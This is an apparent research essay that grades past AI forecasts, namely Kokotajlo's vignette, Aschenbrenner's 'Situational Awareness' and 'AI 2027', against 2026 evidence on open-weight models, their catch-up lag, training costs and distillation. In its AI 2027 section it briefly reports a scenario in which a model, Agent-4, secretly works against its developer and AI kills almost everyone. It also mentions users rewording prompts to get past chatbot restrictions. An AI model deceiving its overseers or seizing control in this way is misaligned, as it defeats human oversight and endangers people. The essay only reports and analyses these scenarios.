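| | Algorithmic gain per year | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|
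| Cotra's forecast | 30% | 3.7 times |
| Kokotajlo's story | 58% | 10 times |
| Later estimate | 200% | 243 times |

If the later estimate is right, better algorithms alone cut the cost by more than the hundredfold Kokotajlo predicted in total. He correctly predicted that the cost would fall but underestimated how fast.

It is tempting to check his ten million dollars against DeepSeek-V3, the open-weight model of December 2024. DeepSeek reported that training took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. At a rental price of $2 an hour, this comes to

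2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

The similarity between the two figures is largely a coincidence. Kokotajlo's ten million is the price in 2025 of something that would have cost a billion in 2020. DeepSeek's figure is the cost of renting chips for V3's final training run. We can't use it to test Kokotajlo's hundredfold fall, because nobody trained a model of V3's quality in 2020 and we don't know what one would have cost then.

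V3 was also a small run by the story's standards. A common rule of thumb estimates the computation in a training run as six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

In Kokotajlo's vignette, the largest training run of 2024 takes about 5 × 10^25 operations, fifteen times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. DeepSeek still reported that V3 performed comparably to leading closed models.

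The $5.6 million also omits most of the cost of producing such a model. DeepSeek stated that the figure excludes earlier research and test runs. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, estimates that experiments took two to four times the reported computation, which would cost about $11 million to $22 million at the same rental price. He estimates that a year of DeepSeek's operations costs closer to $500 million.

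Staff are a large part of the difference. According to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the full development cost of the models it examined in most depth, when their company shares are included. Rental prices err in the other direction, giving figures about twice as high, on average, as the cost of wear on a developer's own chips plus electricity, but this overestimate is small compared with the omitted costs.

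Kokotajlo's broader point still holds. V3 took about an eleventh as many GPU hours to train as Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released only five months earlier, and V3 was the better model.

"What 2026 looks like" does not consider who else might spend ten million dollars. The best models in its 2023 cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. If one of them cost $300 million, an equally good model would cost about $48 million in 2025 and $19 million in 2026 at the vignette's rate of decline. A small business couldn't pay that, but many governments and technology companies could. If just one of them published its model, everyone else would have to pay only for the machines to run it. Catching up should be easier still because nobody in the story trains a much bigger model in 2024.

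Even a company that spends only $19 million on a model may want to charge for it, and Kokotajlo may have assumed that every company would. That was a defensible guess in 2021, but much of his account of 2026 depends on it.

### Google's customers and the Christian Coalition

By 2026, most people in the story spend their time online in one of four territories, each with its own censorship and propaganda. The Western Left, the Western Right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin each rule one.

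One cause is the price of models. The large networks that filter and recommend content are expensive to build and require expertise, so startups and small businesses find it much easier to use Google's software and models, and accept its censorship, than to build their own.

Kokotajlo gives the example of the Mormons, who create their own "Christian Coalition" stack. It includes an email client, a social network, a payment processor and a news aggregator, but it has many bugs and few features. Its censorship and propaganda are years behind the best, because it runs on smaller, older models fine-tuned with less data.

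This is compatible with the cost forecast. The price of any given level of quality falls while the best models keep improving, so a group with little money can afford only an old level. With a good open-weight model, the group could skip the expensive part and would then trail the best models by about as much as open models do, which by 2026 was a matter of months.

Kokotajlo doesn't say whether the Coalition trained, bought or downloaded its models. Downloading them would have been quite plausible in 2021, since GPT-J was small, behind the frontier and free to fine-tune. If he meant that they were downloaded, they are the only open-weight models in the essay.

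Gloo, a real company that makes technology for churches, is a fair comparison. In January 2025 its chairman, the former Intel chief executive Pat Gelsinger, announced that Gloo would use DeepSeek's R1 instead of an OpenAI model for a chatbot named Kallm. Tom's Hardware's *Ex-Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger's startup chose China's DeepSeek instead of OpenAI* reports that Gloo's engineers were already running R1. Silicon UK's *Pat Gelsinger Joins Faith-Based Tech Company Gloo* attributes the choice to R1's open-source licence and ease of integration. Gloo went on to sell AI to Christian companies, and to sell everyone what McEvoy calls "Christian-inspired AI" in *Should AI and Christianity Mix?*.

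In Kokotajlo's story, a Christian organisation in 2026 makes do with old models, and Chinese models belong to a different territory. Gloo chose a near-frontier Chinese model in the month it was released. This was one company's plan, and Gloo may have switched models later, but the plan would have made little sense in the story.

Kokotajlo also describes chatbots from China, Russia and the Western Right as generally less advanced than those of the Western Left. This was still narrowly true of China in October 2026, when Kimi K3.1 Pro came second to Claude Opus 5.5 on Artificial Analysis's index. The prediction of a separate territory was less accurate, because Americans could download Chinese models and change them, including their politics. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had fine-tuned to answer questions that the original either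 refused or answered with the Chinese government's line.

Kokotajlo seems not to have been following China closely when he wrote the piece. The day after posting it, he added a note saying he had just learned of the country's chatbot market, which already had ten million active users.

### The monthly download

One line of the essay could be mistaken for a mention of open weights. In its version of 2026, people have custom AI avatars that play video games with them and chat about the game. Kokotajlo writes that every month "you can download the latest version", which plays more games and is somewhat smarter.

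In the simplest reading, a player downloads an app update for the avatar, and the model runs on the company's servers. The line could also mean that the model runs on the player's own computer. Even then, the model need not be open-weight, because people also download commercial games in a form they cannot readily alter. Nothing in the line suggests that players can retrain the avatar or build something else from it.

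The line about downloads earns no credit, because the rest of the story favours the first reading. When a chatbot offends people, its company changes the training and the chatbot behaves differently. This works only if the company controls the copies that people use. Users get around restrictions by careful wording, such as asking about "anticipation of negative reward" when a company doesn't let its chatbot talk about pain. With open weights they could train the restriction away, or download a copy from somebody who had already done so, as many people now do.

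### Scores

The score depends on how broadly one reads the 2026 passages. On a narrow reading, Kokotajlo says nothing about published weights. On a broad reading, he implies that a small organisation must either use a large company's model, with that company's politics built in, or settle for an inferior one of its own. Good open-weight models give it a third option.

| Element | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
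|---|---|---|
| Strong open-weight models exist | Silent | Wrong: such models were available well before 2026 |
| Lag | Silent | Partly right: groups outside the big companies trail, but by months, where the story has years |
| Who releases them | Silent; China: silent | Silent; China: silent |
| Outside fine-tuners | Partly right: they exist and some make propaganda, though apparently less than in the story | The same |
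| Consequences | Silent | Wrong: Chinese models spread far outside China |

The broad reading has some merit, because the merging of the internet into a few territories in the vignette depends partly on the lack of a good free model. But Kokotajlo wrote only that using Google's models was easier than building your own, which can be true even when open-weight models are common. Closed models still had most of the usage in the estimate that Longpre and colleagues cite. The narrow scores are fairer to his text, though the broad ones help show what he seems to have assumed.

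GPT-J, released two months earlier, had shown that volunteers could train a language model and give it away. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* rates the difficulty of predictions on a five-point scale. A prediction that volunteers would keep releasing models would have rated a 1 or 2, while a prediction that open-weight models would be within months of the frontier by 2026 would have rated a 4 or 5. Missing the harder prediction is understandable. A short story has to leave out almost everything, but the complete omission of volunteers is a little more surprising.

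The one prediction scored partly right deserves only modest credit for difficulty, because the idea was already in circulation. Kokotajlo linked to a report on AI propaganda from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

### How others graded the essay

Kokotajlo reviewed *What 2026 looks like* in a comment beneath the essay soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. He thought the chatbot part was basically on trend, and he had become a bit less worried about propaganda. In a later reply he admitted that he had expected the public models of December 2022 to be somewhat better than they were. He did not mention BLOOM or Stable Diffusion, which had both come out that summer.

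The February 2025 evaluation on LessWrong graded 35 predictions. Its yearly counts add up to 19 totally correct, 9 ambiguous or partially correct and 7 totally incorrect, although addition errors led it to print the last two totals as 8 and 6. Accuracy was lower for later years, falling from 7 of 9 predictions totally correct for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. None of the predictions it quotes concerns openness, although one is the sentence about companies fine-tuning and distilling their own models. The evaluation stopped at 2024, so it did not grade the later predictions about the fall in costs and the four territories.

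An open-weight model came up in the comments as a measure of computing power. The evaluation originally compared Kokotajlo's figure for the largest training run of 2024 with "v3", apparently DeepSeek-V3. A reader pointed out that Grok-2, from Elon Musk's xAI, had used almost nine times as much computation, and the evaluator changed the entry.

In April 2025 Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo "got it all right", and then listed exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not in 2024 as the essay predicted. AI matched human players at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than predicted, and the predicted rise in AI propaganda did not happen. Alexander did not mention open weights, although R1 had been out for three months. He was checking what Kokotajlo had written, and that kind of check can overlook a major development that the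 essay left out.

Collier's June 2026 interview with Kokotajlo is the most detailed discussion of the essay's later years. Open weights don't come up there either, even when they discuss why the separate territories failed to form. Kokotajlo had already conceded on LessWrong that the Mormon stack "totally didn't happen". In the interview he suggests that technology companies became less openly left-wing, so their opponents had less reason to leave. Collier adds that models from different companies, including Chinese ones, answer controversial political questions in much the same way. A Chinese developer told her that the party line is a crude outer layer on a model that otherwise reflects its training data.

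Open weights removed much of the expense that Kokotajlo thought would keep small groups dependent on Google. If expense had been the main obstacle to partisan chatbots, they should have multiplied once good models were free to download. Collier's impression is that they are simply hard to make. Even xAI, which has far more money than any church, has had only limited success in giving Grok different politics from other chatbots.

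## Situational Awareness (June 2024)

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) forecasts that closed models will pull far ahead of open ones within a couple of years. No other famous vignette of the period makes such an explicit forecast about open weights, and Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* does not discuss them directly.

Most of the 165-page series is argument, but Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, also tells a story with dates. In it, AI systems can do an AI researcher's job by 2027, the US government takes charge of building them by 2027 or 2028, and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) exists by 2030. He spends about a page in total on open source, by which he mostly means open weights.

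### The passages on open source

"Situational Awareness" first mentions open source when discussing the "data wall", the prospect that developers will run out of internet text to train on. Aschenbrenner writes that until recently developers published their best methods, so newcomers and open-source projects could easily keep up. By 2024 companies were looking for ways past the wall, such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and synthetic data (training text written by models), and they kept their findings secret. He expected some companies to succeed and others to get stuck, and open source to have "a much harder time competing".

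The main forecast is in the security chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*. Aschenbrenner writes that open models were "pretty good" in 2024 because the basic recipe had been public. But the leading labs had since stopped publishing, and nearly all progress on algorithms now happened inside them. He therefore expected "far more divergence" between labs, between countries, and between the best closed models and open ones, with a few American labs far ahead unless their secrets leaked.

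In its chapter on China, "Situational Awareness" says that Chinese language models match the second tier of American labs at best and are often copies of American open releases. One example is Yi-34B, whose design was almost identical to that of Meta's Llama 2. The essay links to a discussion on Yi-34B's Hugging Face page, but it treats the model as a sign of dependence on America, not as a case of a Chinese company publishing its own weights.

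*Situational Awareness* discusses open source most fully in a footnote to its case for government control. It argues against publishing everything because the Chinese government would then get superintelligence for free and could build more computing capacity than the United States, while terrorists and rogue states would get new weapons of mass destruction. It also calls open source overrated, because with chip clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars and the key methods secret, only two or three developers would lead. It still expects open models that "lag a couple years" to be important for spreading the technology's benefits.

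The remaining mention is a passing contrast between superintelligence and a harmless open-source software package.

Aschenbrenner knew of Meta and DeepSeek, the companies that would soon prove him wrong. He counts Meta's Llama 3, an open-weight model, among the "current frontier models". One of his links on how mixture-of-experts designs save compute, by using only part of the network for each token, leads to a DeepSeek post.

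### What secrecy was worth

Open models have a supporting role in a larger argument about China. Aschenbrenner estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude a year, which means to about a third. If a lab keeps n years of such improvements secret, a rival without them needs

10^(0.5 × n)

times as much computation to match it. Two years of secrets are worth a cluster ten times larger, and four years a cluster a hundred times larger. He guesses that American export controls on chips raise Chinese developers' computing costs about threefold, so on his figures secrecy could hold China back much more than the controls do. The next breakthroughs would be worth even more, because a developer without them could not get past the data wall.

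Situational Awareness argued that the labs were giving this advantage away. According to its security chapter, thousands of people knew important secrets, hardly anyone had had a background check, and researchers talked about their work at parties. It predicted that if nothing changed, the key breakthroughs would reach the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months. It called for strict vetting, isolated data centres and, eventually, government protection.

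Part of his reason was safety. American developers with a lead of one or two years could pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to check that their systems were under control, but they would have to keep racing if their lead were only one or two months.

Open weights threaten this plan even without spying. If anyone can download a nearly equal model a few months later, secrecy delays a rival by only those few months. The case for secrecy therefore depends on open models falling well behind.

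### Three rounds of catching up

Aschenbrenner was right that reinforcement learning would bring the next breakthrough. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI did not publish the training method, so its release was a good test of whether secrecy could open a lasting gap.

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, along with a paper describing its own method. R1 was initially 12.1 points behind on the reasoning tests that SemiAnalysis used, and an updated version closed that gap in May.

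SemiAnalysis sees this as one turn of a cycle in which a leading lab finds a new approach and jumps ahead, then other developers work out what it did, copy it and catch up. The firm divides the history of language models into three eras and measures how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each.

It uses different tests for each era, because developers train towards a popular test until nearly every good model passes it. It tested the earliest models on school mathematics, general knowledge and short programming problems, the reasoning models on competition mathematics and very hard expert questions, and recent models on long tasks in software engineering, web research and office work. It ran most of the tests itself, using the software and hardware that were common when each open model came out.

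| First closed model | Open model that matched it | Catch-up time | Average time between frontier releases | Catch-up time, in releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 months | 213 days | 2.4 |
| o1-preview | DeepSeek R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months | 120 days | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | 51 days | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | 51 days | 3.6 |

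The first figure is measured from GPT-3.5 Turbo's release in March 2023, and the last column is each catch-up time divided by the average time between releases.

SemiAnalysis concludes that the catch-up time halves with each era. Three eras are limited evidence for that pattern, and the result depends on which model starts the latest era. The firm chose Claude Opus 4.5 because it was the first reliable agent, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on the firm's own tests. Counting from GPT-5.2, the catch-up time fell by about 30% rather than by nearly half.

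Open models are catching up in fewer months, but they remain two to four frontier releases behind (last column). If each release brought as much progress as earlier ones, the gap in ability would not have shrunk. Recent releases may have brought less, though, so this count probably understates how much open models have gained.

Neither measure shows a dramatic widening. Even the longest catch-up time, about 17 months, is shorter than the couple of years in Aschenbrenner's footnote, and most of it had already passed when he wrote. His forecast was reasonable in June 2024 because, by SemiAnalysis's measure, no open model had matched GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was then 15 months old.

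### Why estimates of the lag differ

Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by 5 to 22 months in 2024, depending on the task. In 2026, Hugging Face's autumn study put the lag at 2 to 5 months, and *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* put it at 3 to 6. *How far behind are open models?* estimated 8 to 10 months, based on private benchmarks.

Open models probably lag further behind closed ones on private tests, because developers can't prepare for questions they haven't seen. SemiAnalysis warns that developers can build practice tasks that closely resemble those in public tests. Developers of closed models can do this too, so it shortens the estimated lag only if developers of open models do it more.

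Test scores also leave out some of what users want. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's combined tests, but the firm's staff still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better products around it. The scores of DeepSeek's R1 also made it look closer to its closed rivals than most customers found it to be. SemiAnalysis exaggerates when it says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, despite the attention it drew, since Gloo at least planned a product on it.

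Averages of completed catch-ups can also make the lag look too short, because they leave out cases where no open model has caught up yet. In October 2026, for example, open models had yet to match Claude Opus 5.5 on Artificial Analysis's index, where Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was still three points short. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index on 3 December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026).

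All these 2026 figures are below Epoch's upper figure for 2024, and most are close to its lower one. The gap clearly didn't widen dramatically among released models, though the figures don't prove a steady decline because the methods differ.

### Models that nobody outside can use

Release dates hide part of the lag, because a closed model exists before its developer sells it. The lag since the end of training is

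lag between releases + closed developer's delay − open developer's delay

GPT-4 was released 218 days after it finished training. If Anthropic's Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, as SemiAnalysis assumes for the sake of argument, Fable was released 114 days later. If a closed developer waits 114 days to release a model and an open developer waits a month, a lag of 4.8 months between releases corresponds to a lag of about seven and a half months between the dates the models finished training.

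This lengthens the lag but does not explain why it shrank. SemiAnalysis points out that long delays are not new, and GPT-4's delay was almost twice as long as the one it assumes for Mythos.

Some models may never be released. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future ones internal. Nobody outside the companies knows how many months ahead these models are, so the gap between closed and open models could be much larger than published estimates.

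This is the best defence of Aschenbrenner's wider argument, because the systems he worried about most would work inside the labs on AI research. In his intelligence explosion, algorithms improve by five orders of magnitude in a year instead of half of one. The same lag of 4.8 months would then be worth a hundredfold difference in computation:

10^(5 × 0.4) = 100

At the ordinary rate of progress, the small lag in 2026 is worth about 1.6 times as much computation, and even a ten-month lag is worth only about 2.6 times. "Situational Awareness" predicted a moat worth 10 to 100 times as much computation over the next couple of years, but no such moat appeared among public models. This doesn't show that a small lag would be harmless during an intelligence explosion.

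### The grades and the objections

In June 2025, Nathan Delisle published an audit of the essay, checking the trends in computation and algorithms one by one. According to *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, Delisle found that the evidence roughly supported the predicted pace of progress, though individual models were up to half an order of magnitude above or below the trend.

The scorecard came out in June 2026 and grades eight predictions. Three are on track, two are open and two are too early to judge. The only one marked wrong is the prediction that open source would fade and secret algorithms would give America a lasting advantage. The grader calls this the essay's clearest miss, and discloses that Claude did much of the research for the scorecard.

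The grader's word "fade" is too strong, since Aschenbrenner expected open models to fall behind but still be important. Qwen 3.7 Max, one of the scorecard's two examples, was a closed model. Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 would have been better examples, since both are open and matched closed models that were about six months old. The grade of "wrong" still stands after these corrections.

Aschenbrenner wrote about a widening gap between open and closed models and roughly estimated its size, and his recommendations depend on that broader claim. The forecast therefore can't be defended as predicting only that the very best models would stay closed.

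The commenter who thought open models were still far behind called the forecast a miss, but not a clear one, and added that investors were putting so much money into closed developers that they evidently believed these companies had a durable advantage. The grader agreed that the margin was not huge, but argued that a company can profit from being first even if others catch up months later. Aschenbrenner's plan needed more than that, because it was meant to keep the capability from China. If anyone can download a nearly equal model a few months later, securing the labs only delays China's access.

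The commenter is right about revenue. SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue between May 2025 and August 2026, when open models were catching up faster than ever. It also reports that Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. Tokens from open models are much cheaper, so their high volume is compatible with Anthropic's revenue growth. These figures suggest that closed developers have a commercial advantage that does not depend on a long lead.

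The grader also said in advance that either of two conditions would reopen the verdict. The first is a gap of more than about 18 months for two frontier generations in a row, which is demanding because no completed catch-up in SemiAnalysis's data took that long. The second is proof that open models owe much of their performance to distillation, together with a lasting way to block it.

### The dispute over distillation

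The security chapter is about protecting model weights and algorithmic secrets. Distillation requires neither, because it uses the model's answers, which any paying customer can collect. Guards and isolated data centres can't prevent this as long as the lab sells the public access to the model.

Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026) describes the disagreement behind the US security agencies' September 2026 accusation against six Chinese companies. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competitors. Chinese officials had reportedly defended it as a standard technique in talks in July 2026. An unnamed American official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

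The evidence favours the second view, though not decisively. The scorecard cites Epoch AI's judgment that DeepSeek made two real advances in model design: a form of attention that needs much less memory to keep track of earlier text, and a mixture-of-experts design with many small parts. A developer can't learn such designs from a chatbot's answers. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained to imitate a stronger model copied its style better than its accuracy.

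But distillation has probably improved a lot since then, and a company could combine its own good designs with much copied data. Kimi K3.1 Pro's second place on the October index doesn't rule out distillation, because a model can learn from several others that are equal or stronger. Nobody has published what the leading Chinese models would score without distillation.

The grader argues that distillation makes Aschenbrenner's forecast look worse, since a lead that competitors can copy cheaply gives the leader little protection. That holds as long as the labs sell their best models. If distillation is the main cause of China's progress, the labs could widen the gap by detecting it or by withholding their strongest models. If it is one cause among several, blocking it would slow Chinese developers but not stop them.

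Withholding models would also conflict with the essay's revenue forecast. Aschenbrenner expected a large technology company to be earning $100 billion a year from AI by about mid-2026, and he expected such revenue to encourage investment in ever larger clusters. To earn that much, a company has to give a huge number of customers outputs that a competitor could train on. It could protect its lead by selling weaker models and keeping the best ones for its own research, but that would reduce its revenue.

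### Scores

Aschenbrenner predicted that the gaps would widen over "the next couple years". That period ended in mid-2026, so the prediction is due for scoring. The scores cover only public models because nobody outside the labs can measure unreleased ones.

| Claim | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Leading labs have stopped publishing their advances | Partly right | They kept training recipes secret, but every major lab was publishing research on longer reasoning by mid-2024, according to SemiAnalysis |
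| The gap between labs widens | Wrong | Anthropic, Moonshot, OpenAI and Google were within five points of one another on Artificial Analysis's index in October 2026 |
| The gap between countries widens | Wrong | China's best public model went from over a year behind to second place |
| The gap between closed and open models widens | Wrong | Most estimates for 2026 are two to ten months |
| Two or three developers lead | Partly right | Three American companies were near the top, but so was Moonshot |
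| Open models lag by a couple of years but spread the benefits | Partly right | They spread widely, with a much shorter lag |

Aschenbrenner's prediction about countries could also be scored as partly right. He predicted a wide American lead only if the labs protected their secrets, and warned that China would otherwise steal them and catch up. China did catch up, but published research, Chinese companies' own work and distillation explain at least part of its progress, and none of these involves stealing secrets from a lab.

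The warning about theft doesn't make the forecast about open models any more accurate. A government that stole a decisive military technology would presumably keep it to itself, but DeepSeek and Moonshot published their weights.

*Situational Awareness* is scored on the same five elements as every other vignette. Aschenbrenner is partly right about the existence of strong open-weight models, because he expected useful ones but none near the frontier. He is wrong about how far they would lag behind it. He does not predict who will release them, in China or elsewhere, and says nothing about outside fine-tuners. On consequences, he is right that open models would spread the benefits of AI, but it is too early to score his warning about open-source superintelligence.

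## AI 2027 (April 2025)

*AI 2027* appeared on 3 April 2025, ten months after Aschenbrenner's essay and less than three months after DeepSeek released R1. Aschenbrenner had expected open models to fall far behind, yet R1 came close to OpenAI's best public model. *AI 2027* mentions an open-weight model in its account of 2026, but only in part of a sentence. Most of the story is about weights that companies and governments try to keep secret.

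The authors invented a company called OpenBrain so as not to single out a real one. It leads the field, with its competitors three to nine months behind. The leading Chinese company is DeepCent, which stands in for DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and others. OpenBrain numbers its models:

- Agent-0 is its latest public model in late 2025.
- Agent-1 speeds up AI research. OpenBrain trains it in late 2025 and releases it in early 2026. A cheaper version, Agent-1-mini, follows late that year.
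- Agent-2, from January 2027, stays inside the company.
- Agent-3, from March 2027, writes code better than the best human programmers. The public gets a smaller version, Agent-3-mini, in July.
- Agent-4, from September 2027, does AI research better than any human and secretly works against OpenBrain.

The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds safer models, and humanity survives.

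### Where open weights come up

The table lists the passages in the main text that mention open models, or that would read differently if good open models were available.

| Date in the story | Passage | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | An open-weight model matches or exceeds Agent-0 | Due |
| Mid-2026 | A footnote uses DeepSeek R1 to measure how far China is behind | Background |
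| Mid to late 2026 | Chinese companies pool their research, then their weights | Due |
| Late 2026 | OpenBrain releases Agent-1-mini, which is easier to fine-tune | Due |
| January 2027 | A footnote mentions how DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.1 filtered training data | Background |
| February 2027 | China steals the weights of Agent-2 | Not yet due |
| July 2027 | Officials fear what terrorists could do with Agent-3-mini's weights | Not yet due |
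| Late 2027, slowdown ending | Activists bring up open source | Not yet due |
| December 2027, slowdown ending | DeepSeek-V3 serves as an example of clever work with few chips | Background |

The sentence about activists reads, in full, "Activists talk about UBI [universal basic income] and open source." It comes near the start of the slowdown ending, in a list of public demands after a leaked memo reveals that Agent-4 may be out of control. Congress responds with payments to people who have lost their jobs, and both parties later promise a basic income. Nobody responds to the demand for open source, and it doesn't come up again. AI 2027 doesn't specify whether the activists want companies to publish weights, publish code or give the public more control in some other way.

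This passage is set in late 2027, so it can't be scored yet, but events have already made it look odd. In July 2025, less than four months after the story came out, the White House called for federal support of open-weight models, a position AI 2027 attributes to protesters.

### The open-weight model of early 2026

By early 2026 in the story, several of OpenBrain's competitors have released models at least as good as its Agent-0, "including an open-weights model". OpenBrain then releases Agent-1, which is better and makes fewer mistakes.

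*AI 2027* therefore does mention open models, contrary to the criticism that it never does. It links the phrase to the Open Source Initiative's page on open weights, which leaves little doubt about the meaning. Its authors added notes and corrections on the website during 2025, some of them about their forecasts for AI coding, but did not change this sentence.

A fairer criticism is that AI 2027 does little with the idea. The open model has no name, developer or country. Nobody in the story downloads it, builds a product on it or removes its safeguards. Its only effect is to add to the competition that prompts OpenBrain to release Agent-1, and the closed competitors alone might have been enough to prompt that release.

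The sentence also implies that the open model lags Agent-0 by less than about eight months, because it matches Agent-0 before Agent-1 comes out. AI 2027 predicts in a footnote that OpenBrain will release models more often than every eight months, but leaves out the minor releases for brevity. This suggests that about eight months pass between Agent-0 and Agent-1.

### Kimi K2.6 and the models of late 2025

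Agent-0 is fictional, so testing the sentence requires substituting a real model. The obvious choice is the best public model of late 2025, but no company led as clearly as OpenBrain does in the story. When the AI Futures Project graded this part of its scenario, it put the lead among the top American companies at zero to two months. One reader commented that it no longer made sense to speak of a leader, because each company was ahead in different areas.

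Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December, could each reasonably be treated as the real counterpart of Agent-0. In SemiAnalysis's tests, the first open-weight model to match Claude Opus 4.5 was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, in April 2026, 4.8 months after Opus 4.5's release. The first to match GPT-5.2 was GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, in June, after six months.

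AI 2027 divides 2026 into early, mid and late. If each part lasts four months, Kimi K2.6 arrived just in time and GLM-5.2 was a month or two late. Either model is close enough in substance and date for the prediction to count as right.

*How far behind are open models?* estimates a longer lag on private benchmarks, of eight to ten months. With that lag, an open model would have caught up with these two between late July and mid-October 2026. The prediction would then be partly right, because the catch-up happened, but several months later than in the story.

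Kimi K2.6 caught up with the real leaders of late 2025, but that may also have been easier than matching Agent-0, because those leaders were behind the story's schedule. AI 2027 predicted that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the middle of 2025. The best score by then was 74.5%, and the best at the end of the year was 81%. Agent-0 is OpenBrain's public model some months after the middle of 2025, so it would presumably score at least 85%.

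That doesn't lower the sentence's score, because the sentence is about how open models compare with the leading company's product, and AI 2027 was right about that.

### Ten to the twenty-seventh operations

A stricter test uses the only technical figure that AI 2027 gives for Agent-0, which is the amount of computation used to train it. OpenBrain trained Agent-0 with 10^27 operations, 50 times as many as AI 2027 gives for GPT-4. Agent-1 took four times as many as Agent-0, according to a chart on the website.

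No open-weight model is known to have reached 10^27 operations by December 2026. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24, or one three-hundredth as many. Llama 3.1 405B came closer, because it uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 operations

This is still only about a twenty-seventh of Agent-0's total.

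Kimi K3 has far more parameters, 2.8 trillion. If it uses the same share of them for each token as V3, about 5.5%, then roughly 154 billion are active at a time. To reach Agent-0's total, Moonshot would have had to train it on

10^27 ÷ (6 × 154 × 10^9) ≈ 1.1 × 10^15 tokens

That is 1,100 trillion tokens, more than 70 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. This formula leaves out the computation used for reinforcement learning, but that would have to multiply the total many times over to close the gap.

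Money is one obstacle. A run 300 times as large as V3's, on the same chips at the same rental price, would cost about $1.7 billion. A developer that publishes its weights would find that harder to earn back than OpenBrain would, because other companies could also sell the model.

On this reading the prediction is wrong, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell. But the closed developers may also have fallen short of the scenario's forecast. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that no leading company had carried out a substantially larger training run than the one for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which came out before the scenario. It called this estimate extremely uncertain because companies no longer disclose the size of their training runs.

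The comparison with the models of late 2025 is the main score, because people download a model for what it can do, and a developer with better methods can get the same ability from less computation. The computing figure is less important, but it shows that AI 2027 probably overestimated how much computation all developers would use, including open ones.

### R1 as a measure of the race

In AI 2027, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain's best models by mid-2026. A footnote compares this gap with the one between DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, and OpenAI's o1, which it dates to December 2024. AI 2027 calls R1 competitive with o1 but considers the true gap wider than a month, because OpenAI probably had a model as good as R1 a few months before o1 came out.

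The public record supports them, since OpenAI had released o1-preview four months before R1, which did not match it at first.

The footnote doesn't mention that DeepSeek published R1's weights, although publication changes what the gap means. A six-month gap between two companies that keep their weights private shows how long the second needs to catch up with the first. If the second company publishes its weights, everyone else catches up at the same time, including other American companies, small countries and criminals. AI 2027 treats R1 only as evidence about China's position in a race between two sides.

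AI 2027 overlooks openness in the same way elsewhere. In January 2027, OpenBrain trains Agent-2 on huge amounts of text that other models have written, after filtering it for quality. A footnote gives one way to do this, rejection sampling, in which a developer has a model write many answers and keeps only the good ones. The footnote could cite DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.1 as examples because DeepSeek and Meta had published papers on their methods along with the weights. In the story, the leading closed company uses a technique that open developers had described publicly, but nobody remarks on it.

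DeepCent's six-month lag was a good forecast, close to the estimate for DeepSeek V4 in *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*. However, *AI 2027* seems to count unreleased models too, and nobody outside the American companies can measure a gap that includes them.

### One national collective or several rivals

AI 2027 differs most from the real 2026 in its account of how Chinese AI is organised. In the scenario, the General Secretary of the Communist Party begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026, and over the following year the companies' best researchers merge into a single collective under DeepCent. Almost half of China's AI computing power already serves the collective, and more than 80% of new chips go to a secure site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. The companies immediately start sharing ideas, and by the end of 2026 they also share model weights and divide tasks among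 their data centres.

In the real 2026, Chinese companies competed with each other. Moonshot and Alibaba launched rival flagships within a month of each other, and DeepSeek released V4 separately. This rivalry was already visible by the end of the scenario's first year. In *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions*, the investor Toews (2025) named DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, each from a different company, as open-weight models superior to Meta's Llama 4.

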